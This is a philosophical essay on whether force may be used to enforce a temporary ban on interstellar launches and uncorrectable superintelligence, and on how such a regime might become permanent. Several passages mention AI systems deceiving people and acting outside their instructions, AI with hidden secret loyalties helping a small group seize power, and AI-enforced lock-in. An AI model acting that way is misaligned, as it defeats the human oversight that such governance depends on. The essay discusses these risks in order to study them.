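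Nozick read the condition more generously, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains. Other people can complain only if the claim leaves them worse off overall, apparently compared with a world in which the resources had stayed in common. On this reading, hardly anyone could complain about a launch, since nobody uses the stars today. Luper-Foy objects that a "first come first served" policy completely denies resources to future generations. Varden (2012), in *The Lockean 'Enough-and-as-Good' Proviso*, argues that Locke's followers have not yet shown how to apply the condition without undermining one of their own guiding intuitions. Nearly any reading allows a claim to one star, but Nozick's is about the only one that allows unlimited replication.

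### Force against a risk

On premise 3, Mill thought that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in to prevent it. He also warned that governments can abuse prevention more easily than punishment, because they can portray almost any freedom as making some crime easier. During a long reflection, an ambitious official could make that claim about robotics, astronomy and most of chemistry.

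Nozick began his discussion of risk with private protection agencies, some of which might punish innocent people. He thought others could suppress reckless agencies outright but should leave alone any that were no more dangerous than a careful one. They could also forbid moderately risky agencies, but had to compensate anyone the ban put at a disadvantage. He applied the same principle to anyone forbidden to do things that "only might harm others".

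If a launch might kill everyone, other people may forbid it in advance rather than allow it and make those responsible pay for any damage afterwards. Nozick gave two reasons why relying on compensation often fails. Nobody can compensate a person for being killed. And if people could break arms as long as they paid the victims, many others would live in fear without ever receiving anything. Both problems arise when an act might kill everyone.

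Whether those enforcing the wait would owe the refusers compensation depends on how reckless the refusers' act is. A company rushing out a superintelligence that it had little reason to think it could control would deserve none. A careful group with a well-tested probe that could copy itself only a few times would probably be an intermediate case, and others should compensate it for being stopped.

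The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that compensation can make up for a loss but not for the wrong of using someone without their consent. Nozick also seems to have assumed that nobody would fear the enforcers, which is hard to believe of a regime with interceptors. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's larger argument fails at every step. Even so, the compensation principle is a reasonable rule of fairness, and people can accept it without believing that it justifies a state.

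### What waiting costs those who refuse

Premise 4 depends on who is waiting and for what. Someone dying of a disease that superintelligence might cure could lose decades of life by waiting, while someone who merely hopes that humanity will settle the galaxy loses a hope if they die before the reflection ends.

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would immediately stop all these deaths. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by about 7.5 points, which is plausible if the early systems are as unreliable as those of 2026. After a century nearly everyone now alive would be dead, so their interests alone could hardly justify a wait that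 long. The dying have a strong claim to a short ban on superintelligence and to generous funding for medical research in the meantime, including research that uses AI that people can still correct.

Mill wrote about the Mormons, a minority that wanted only to leave. Mobs had killed their founder and driven them into the desert, and some people in Britain still wanted to send an expedition to make them give up polygamy. Mill strongly disapproved of polygamy, but thought that only tyrannical principles could justify stopping the Mormons from living as they pleased in a "remote corner of the earth", provided they committed no aggression against other nations and let dissatisfied members leave freely.

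Settlers around another star could promise to meet both conditions, but nobody could enforce that promise on them or their descendants. Children born there would have no ship home, and Cockell argued in *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008) that people who depend on one another for air and water are unusually easy to control. He expected space to produce "some of the most appalling tyrannies that human society can contrive". But the minority could reply that it already lives under a tyranny, and that stopping it from leaving would protect hypothetical children while real children suffer.

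People fleeing persecution have a good reason to leave the solar system, and keeping them in is wrong unless someone gives them safety. They could have a self-governing settlement within the solar system, where inspectors could check for launchers and residents would be free to move out. If the restraint regime itself is persecuting them, it can hardly claim to be protecting everyone. Their probe would still pose a risk, so someone who cares only about outcomes might stop them anyway, but most other moral views would side with the refugees.

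A religious community that regards its values as settled could keep living by them under a narrow ban and send missionaries to everyone else. It would lose only the chance to fill other star systems with its followers before anyone else had a say. If it claims that chance because its beliefs are true, it is using what Mill called "the logic of persecutors", who think they may coerce others because they are right. Defenders of the ban need to avoid the same mistake. They can justify the ban by how the launch would affect other people, without claiming that the community is wrong or too sure of itself.

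The ban becomes harder to defend if the faith commands its members to settle the stars. Mill remarked that a Muslim majority that banned pork would be interfering with private tastes but not persecuting anyone for religion, since no religion requires eating pork. Banning something that a religion does require comes closer to persecution. Biocentrists who feel obliged to spread life are in the same position. Neither group can expect permission to impose a permanent risk on everyone, but both have a strong claim to another way of doing their duty. Biocentrists, for example, could study which planets are lifeless and store spores for a launch that others might later approve.

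Some people will deny that the deliberating body has any authority over them. They may be right, since few people would have voted for it and Nozick thought that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on". But the right to stop a dangerous act does not depend on authority. We may stop a poisoner who does not recognise the police, and Mill gave this right to private individuals as well as officials. The refusers can fairly reject anything beyond that. The body may not make them take part in the reflection or fund it, or punish them for disobedience alone, and its conclusions would not bind them just because it had reached them.

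Those who refuse to wait could also demand proof. Nozick held that it is wrong to punish even a guilty person without good grounds for believing them guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this shows that others may forbid such punishment, or only that it is a bad way to behave. Either way, a regime that acted on secret evidence would give sceptics a good reason to resist it.

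### Whether the ban is neutral

A long reflection favors some moral views over others, though its supporters often present it as fair to all of them because it leaves every option open. The reasons for waiting may be neutral, but during the wait, people who think humanity should never leave the solar system get what they want, and people who want to settle the galaxy do not. The delay also suits people who are already rich, safe and in charge on Earth.

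Delay is also a loss on some other moral views. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg estimate that the expansion of the universe puts about a billion potentially habitable planets out of reach each year. A biocentrist will mind this, although the planets lost in a century would be a tiny fraction of those within reach. A welfarist who expects those planets to fill with starving animals won't. Sandberg supports the pause but warns that "we cannot wait too long".

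*A longtermist case for directed panspermia* sees a greater potential harm from waiting. It proposes sending life elsewhere as a "biotic hedge" in case a catastrophe destroys all life on Earth. Because that loss would be irreversible, a cautious biocentrist could argue for launching now in much the same way as Peppiatt argues against it, so appealing to caution does not settle the question. But the hedge is hardly urgent. The essay estimates that the Sun will engulf the Earth in about four billion years, and most disasters that would kill every human would leave plenty of microbes alive.

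A ban on launches could be fairer if it also applied to its supporters. People who oppose settlement could make their preference permanent by adopting a prohibition that nobody could repeal, or by sending guard probes to turn everyone back. The regime should forbid both for the same reason it forbids launches. It should also pay for research on settlement, so that those who favor it are ready if they win the argument. Even then, people who are content with the present would lose less by waiting, which is a reason for them to pay most of the compensation.

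### How much force, and on what evidence

A simple way to judge force is to multiply the harm of a breach by the chance that force would prevent it, then compare the result with the harm force would do. If a breach would kill eight billion people, bombing a site and killing 100 would pass this test whenever the chance of preventing the breach was above one in 80 million. A regime that followed this rule would bomb many innocent people. Most moral views therefore require a minimum probability before force is allowed, and better evidence for harsher measures.

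It also matters which probability people use, because the chance of grave harm can be much lower than the chance that a site is preparing a breach. Suppose that a site has failed two independent checks, and inspectors think there is an even chance that it is preparing a breach. If the builders would have an even chance of success, and a successful launch would have a one in ten chance of doing grave harm, the chance of grave harm is one in forty. Officials who were fairly sure that they had found a launcher could easily forget to account for the chance that the launch would fail or would do no grave harm.

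The table suggests minimum standards. The percentages are rough judgments, and someone who cares more about liberty would raise them.

| Measure | Evidence needed about the group | Chance that it is preparing a breach | Chance that such a breach would do grave harm | What the group should get if it is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying materials | None, if the item has almost no other use | No minimum | Any that scientific evidence supports | A quick appeal and help finding a substitute |
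| Inspection | One credible warning sign | About 1% | Any that scientific evidence supports | Payment for lost work, and protection of its secrets |
| Seizure | Several independent signs, and a hearing | Above 50% | About 1% | Its equipment back, with damages |
| Armed attack | Direct proof that the act is imminent and nothing gentler will work | Above 95% | About 10% | Damages and a public inquiry, though nothing could make up for deaths |

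The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli argues that it is normally wrong to impose a risk on future generations if it threatens their ability to meet their physical needs and scientifically based scenarios support the risk assessment. Uncorrectable superintelligence comes closer to meeting the second condition than interstellar settlement does, because researchers have already watched AI systems deceive people and act outside their instructions. Nobody has any evidence about how a society around another star would behave.

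Mill's treatment of poisons is a good model for the mildest measures. If people used poison only for murder, governments could rightly ban it. Since it has other uses, he suggested that sellers record each buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because that would make poison expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. The same approach would mean a register for robotics parts and a ban on complete replicators designed for launch.

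Mistaken inspections are cheap to compensate. If a hundred false alarms a year each cost an innocent company $1 million in lost work, compensating all the companies would cost $100 million. Seizure needs much stronger evidence because it can ruin a company, although a court can still return what officials took.

Armed attack raises moral objections that estimating probabilities cannot settle. Nozick held that a person may not kill one innocent to stop a murderer from killing three others, though he left open whether this still applies when the alternative is a catastrophe. On his view, enforcers might be allowed to shoot at people who were knowingly about to launch, but not to bomb a factory full of unsuspecting workers. Attacking a nuclear power would endanger far more people. If an attack carried a 1% chance of a war that killed a billion people, it would cause ten million expected deaths.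 It could still be justified if it was likely to stop a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths. It would be very hard to justify the same attack to stop a probe that threatened nobody alive.

### Who may be stopped, and what others owe them

Nearly every moral view discussed here would allow force against someone about to create an uncorrectable superintelligence or take permanent control of everyone else. Both acts threaten people now alive, so Mill's harm principle applies, and victims who were dead or permanently powerless could never be compensated. The builders' sincerity might affect their punishment, but not whether others may stop them.

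The next clearest case for coercion is a group launching probes that copy themselves without limit. The probes would leave nothing for anyone else, which violates Locke's condition on most readings, and people who worry about suffering or lost options would also object. Only a strict believer in first come, first served would have to let the launch go ahead. But the harm would fall mainly on people in the distant future, so the case for denying the group materials and seizing its launchers is much stronger than the case for killing anyone.

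Views diverge over a group that wants to settle one star and stay there. People who think mainly about astronomical suffering or galaxy-wide disasters would stop the group, because nobody could guarantee what its descendants would do. Mill and Nozick would probably have let the group leave if it could show that its probe would stop copying itself. Defenders of a restraint regime who want wide support should therefore use only the milder measures against such groups and compensate them well.

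Money would be poor compensation for most of these people. The dying need medical research and a short ban. The devout and the biocentrists need a fair chance to persuade everyone else and a guaranteed place in any later settlement. All of them should be free to argue against the ban without being treated as suspects. A persecuted minority needs somewhere safe to live before anyone dismantles its ship, because a promise of later safety would mean little to people who had good reason to flee.

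## The risk that temporary enforcement becomes permanent

The people held back by a restraint regime benefit from compensation and a place in later settlement only if the regime eventually ends, which it might not. To keep every option open, humanity may have to give somebody the power to stop any government or company on Earth. Whoever holds that power can also close options, so enforcing a long reflection may cause the lock-in it is meant to prevent.

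A tyrant could cause it by seizing the regime's weapons. But the regime could also become permanent without anyone seizing anything.

### How people might stop wanting it to end

Hanson suspects that the regime might never end, and his reasoning runs as follows.

1. For centuries, the regime would allow only the changes that philosophical discussion needed.
2. Living that way would change people's values, including how they felt about change itself.
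3. Many would come to see a static world of debate as proper, and even ideal.
4. If ending the regime took a strong consensus, any small group could veto the end.
5. So there is a very real possibility that the regime would continue forever.

A hypothetical example shows how premises 3 and 4 could combine. Suppose 5% of people initially want the reflection to last forever, and every 25 years a tenth of everyone else adopts their view. If ending the reflection requires 90% agreement, this group will be large enough to block the end after 25 years. If it requires two-thirds, that will take a century, and if it requires a simple majority, 175 years.

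Much of the argument's force depends on the ban being wide, as Premise 1 describes. Under a narrow ban, people would see their economy and culture change every decade and would have less reason to think of stasis as normal, though they would still get used to nobody leaving the solar system. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that limits on physical progress could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. If so, people under a wide ban might gradually lose the ability to notice that they ought to end it.

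Ord seems to share part of this worry. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai hopes that humanity can keep correcting its flaws as long as nobody gets "the power to permanently derail such progress". Ord replied that he wanted to continue the messy process of philosophy, politics and religion that has improved morality so far, and that attempts to formalise it could increase the chance of getting stuck. Dai also fears that people might end the process too early out of collective overconfidence, so making the regime easy to end is not necessarily safer.

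### Why AI could make it last

Regimes have ended because rulers died, successors disagreed, officials stopped believing in the regime or neighbours invaded. In "AGI and Lock-in", Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could remove all these causes.

An institution could store a detailed description of its goals digitally, perhaps with emulations of its founders' brains to consult about cases they had not foreseen. Error correction would keep the record exact. If the institution kept nine copies, and each bit in each copy had a one in 1,000 chance of damage between checks, it could reset every bit to the value held by most copies. The chance of a check setting a given bit wrong would be about one in eight trillion. AI systems would carry out the goals, and the institution could compare the systems with one another and reset them from the originals before they drifted. If it also had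 overwhelming military and economic power, no rebel or rival could interfere.

Exact storage protects the words of a goal but not a machine's interpretation of them. The argument therefore depends heavily on people being able to build AI that faithfully pursues what its founders meant, and AI systems in 2026 are not that reliable. Any misunderstanding in the originals would last as long as the goal.

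The other crucial assumption is dominance. Goldstein and Salib object that no institution has ever had that much power, but this objection is weaker against a restraint regime, which would need most of that power to do its job. The institution's members must also want to keep it as it is. Members of a regime meant to be temporary would not want that at first, but Hanson's mechanism could change their minds.

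In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later wrote that he had long feared a world government might rot, destroy its own civilisation or forbid settlement of the universe. He wasn't worried about this happening soon, because present forms of government seem too incompetent to run the world and would probably not last long if they tried. He changed his mind because of futarchy, his own proposal that voters choose measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A world futarchy told to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents might suppress rivals very effectively while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

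That goal is uncomfortably close to that of a restraint regime, which would also have to stay in charge for centuries and keep people content enough not to rebel. Advanced AI might make such a regime competent without any betting markets. One reader replied that the UN, the WTO, NATO and the EU are all getting weaker, but none of them has had the tools a restraint regime would need. A regime as weak as the UN would probably fail to stop a breach.

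### Laws that expire

MacAskill favours laws with expiry dates, and writing for Forethought he suggests that a law could expire after the world had done a certain amount of computation, rather than on a calendar date. This would suit a reflection that relied on AI, since the law would expire sooner if machines did more thinking. If annual computation doubled every year, a law set to expire after twenty times the first year's total would last a little over four years. But whoever owned the most chips could make the law expire early by running useless calculations.

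Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that laws should expire, because the earth belongs to the living and one generation cannot bind the next. He calculated the term from a French table of 23,994 deaths, which implied that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". With modern lifespans, the same method would give more than thirty years. If people stopped dying of old age, it might give centuries, so a long reflection would need to set a fixed number of years instead.

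Jefferson also explained why the right to repeal a law is no substitute for automatic expiry. Factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent a majority from repealing a law, so inaction favors those who want to keep it. Hanson's small group with a veto would benefit from inaction in the same way. If the regime expired automatically, inaction would instead favor those who want it to end.

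Madison replied the following February, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that this could be dangerous. A government that people revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each deadline might create new factions. If renewal failed, there might be no government for a time. The obstacles to repeal would also hinder renewal. He preferred to assume that people consent to old laws unless they object.

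Madison probably has the better argument about ordinary laws. His worry about a gap in the law is even more serious for a ban on probes, since a group with a finished launcher would need only a few hours to use it. But his remedy of treating silence as consent is what Hanson fears, because after 300 years of habit, silence would be weak evidence that people had consented.

An expiry clause could fail if the enforcers ignored the date, or if the body that votes on renewal approved it every time without debate. A court could object, but it would have no force of its own. A stronger protection would be to build interceptors and inspection systems that shut down unless several governments supply new codes each term, or to staff the regime with law-following AI that treats orders after the deadline as unlawful. Either measure would stop the enforcers from staying on without permission, but neither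 would prevent renewal without debate, and a deadlock over renewal would disarm the regime.

### Intelsat's interim agreement

MacAskill's precedent, the satellite network Intelsat, avoided Madison's gap. The 1964 text, in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference to meet within three months of the committee's report. The members aimed to have new terms in force by the start of 1970. The interim terms had no expiry date and stayed in effect until the new ones replaced them.

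The United States had a reason to delay replacing Intelsat's interim terms, under which it began with 60.1% of the votes. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The new terms took effect in February 1973, three years late, but they did reduce American power. They capped the American vote at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, the American company that had run the system.

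Intelsat is a real case of a dominant country, the United States, signing temporary terms and later giving up control. But the other members had leverage that they would lack under a restraint regime. Any of them could leave on three months' notice, whereas a restraint regime could hardly let a member leave and build a launcher. The United States needed other countries to permit ground stations, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. A restraint regime might have to stop rivals from catching up, and if AI did the regime's work, the regime might eventually need nothing from other countries. Intelsat, which governments privatised in 2001, also faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, but a restraint regime would forbid competitors.

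One of Intelsat's voting rules could help with Hanson's veto. For major decisions, the United States needed partners with another 12.5% of the votes, but for some of these decisions, 8.5% was enough after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever.

A long reflection could at first require 80% agreement to end it, then lower the threshold by one percentage point each decade, until a simple majority was enough after 300 years. People who liked the high threshold would try to freeze it, so changing the schedule should also take a large majority. These safeguards would not help if most people had come to love the static world. It would then be unclear whether they had chosen it freely or the regime had shaped them to want it, and outsiders might have no right to overrule them in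 either case.

### Divided control and a single task

Another way to prevent entrenchment is to ensure that nobody can use the regime's force on their own. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* applies this idea to building AGI. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly on AGI development, but to be designed so that the leading country cannot become a dictatorship.

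Suppose five governments each hold a key to the regime's weapons. Over some period, each has a 5% chance of being taken over by people who want to rule forever and a 10% chance of failing to act when a breach occurs.

| Keys needed to use force | Chance that would-be permanent rulers hold enough keys | Chance that too few governments act against a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
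| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

If the two failures are equally bad, three keys are best. This assumes the governments fail independently, which they may not. MacAskill cites work by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how AI could help a small group seize power, for example through AI systems with undetectable secret loyalties. If all five governments bought their military AI from one company, a single hidden loyalty could give one group control of all five keys. MacAskill therefore recommends using several suppliers and having several branches of government provide oversight.

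Divided control offers little protection if the keyholders act together. Five governments that can overrule everyone else might all prefer to keep that power, and only people outside the group would have a strong reason to object. Some keys should therefore go to countries that could never have built a launcher themselves, though these countries would need a way to keep their keys if the great powers demanded them back.

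The regime could also be limited to one task. An enforcer that can only stop interstellar launches would be of little use as a secret police. But someone must be able to change its instructions to end the ban, and that person might expand them instead. The nightwatchman AI that Forethought describes as a lock-in has this problem. The regime could let people delete prohibitions but never add any. This restriction would work only as long as nobody could replace the software or the machine, and it would leave the regime unable to respond to new dangers.

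An enforcement system could become entrenched even if it only ever did its one assigned task. A sealed meter that kept all launchers below 1,000 kilometres per second would never oppress anybody on Earth, but if nobody could remove it, it would put most of the universe out of reach.

### Choosing how strong to make it

Stronger enforcement lowers the chance of a breach and raises the chance that the regime never ends. Imagine six levels of enforcement. At level 0 the chance of a breach is 80%, and each further level halves it. The chance of entrenchment starts at 1% and doubles with each level. At level s:

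B(s) = 0.8 × 2^(−s) and E(s) = 0.01 × 2^s

The last three columns of the table add up the expected harm, and lower numbers are better.

| Level | Chance of breach | Chance of entrenchment | Both equally bad | Entrenchment four times as bad | Breach four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% | 81 | 84 | 321 |
| 1 | 40% | 2% | 42 | 48 | 162 |
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 24 | **36** | 84 |
| 3 | 10% | 8% | **18** | 42 | 48 |
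| 4 | 5% | 16% | 21 | 69 | **36** |
| 5 | 2.5% | 32% | 34.5 | 130.5 | 42 |

The best level of enforcement is the one where a little more would add as much expected harm from entrenchment as it would remove from breaches. In this example, a fourfold disagreement about how bad entrenchment is relative to a breach moves the best level by one. A tenfold error in the chance of entrenchment moves it by about 1.7 levels, and nobody could claim to know that chance to within a factor of ten.

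To find the best point, people would need to know how high each curve starts and how steeply it changes. They could learn something about breaches by hiring teams to hide mock launchers from the inspectors. They have no comparable test for entrenchment, because a regime shows whether it will step down only when it is due to do so. The nearest precedents are Intelsat and national constitutions, and neither involved a world authority backed by advanced AI.

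If enforcement becomes too strict, groups that fear permanent rule have more reason to flee. Beyond that point, further enforcement may raise the risk of breaches as well as the risk of permanent rule. If enforcement is too loose, those who fear a breach may try to disarm others on their own.

Safeguards such as expiry dates and divided keys are valuable because they can reduce the chance of entrenchment at every level. A safeguard that halved that chance would cut the lowest total in the "equally bad" column from 18 to 13 and would justify moving to level 4. This assumes that the safeguard didn't also make a breach more likely, as requiring a fourth key would.

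People who knew both curves perfectly would still choose different levels because they disagree about how bad each outcome is. At Ord's estimated rate, a regime that lasted a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of range. Someone who cares mainly about the total value of the future could tolerate that, but not a regime that lasted until nothing was left to reach. Someone who cares about the people living under the regime would consider the effects on all 40,000 generations. Those who mainly fear that settlers would spread suffering might be fairly content if nobody ever left. Hanson would choose an unrestrained future of competing brain emulations over an eternal reflection, and some of his readers would choose the reverse.

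The people who set up a restraint regime would mostly be those who feared a breach more than a permanent government, so they would probably make it stronger than most people would choose. Those who most feared permanence would need a say in the rules for ending the regime, and they would need it before the regime had any weapons, while the founders still needed their agreement.
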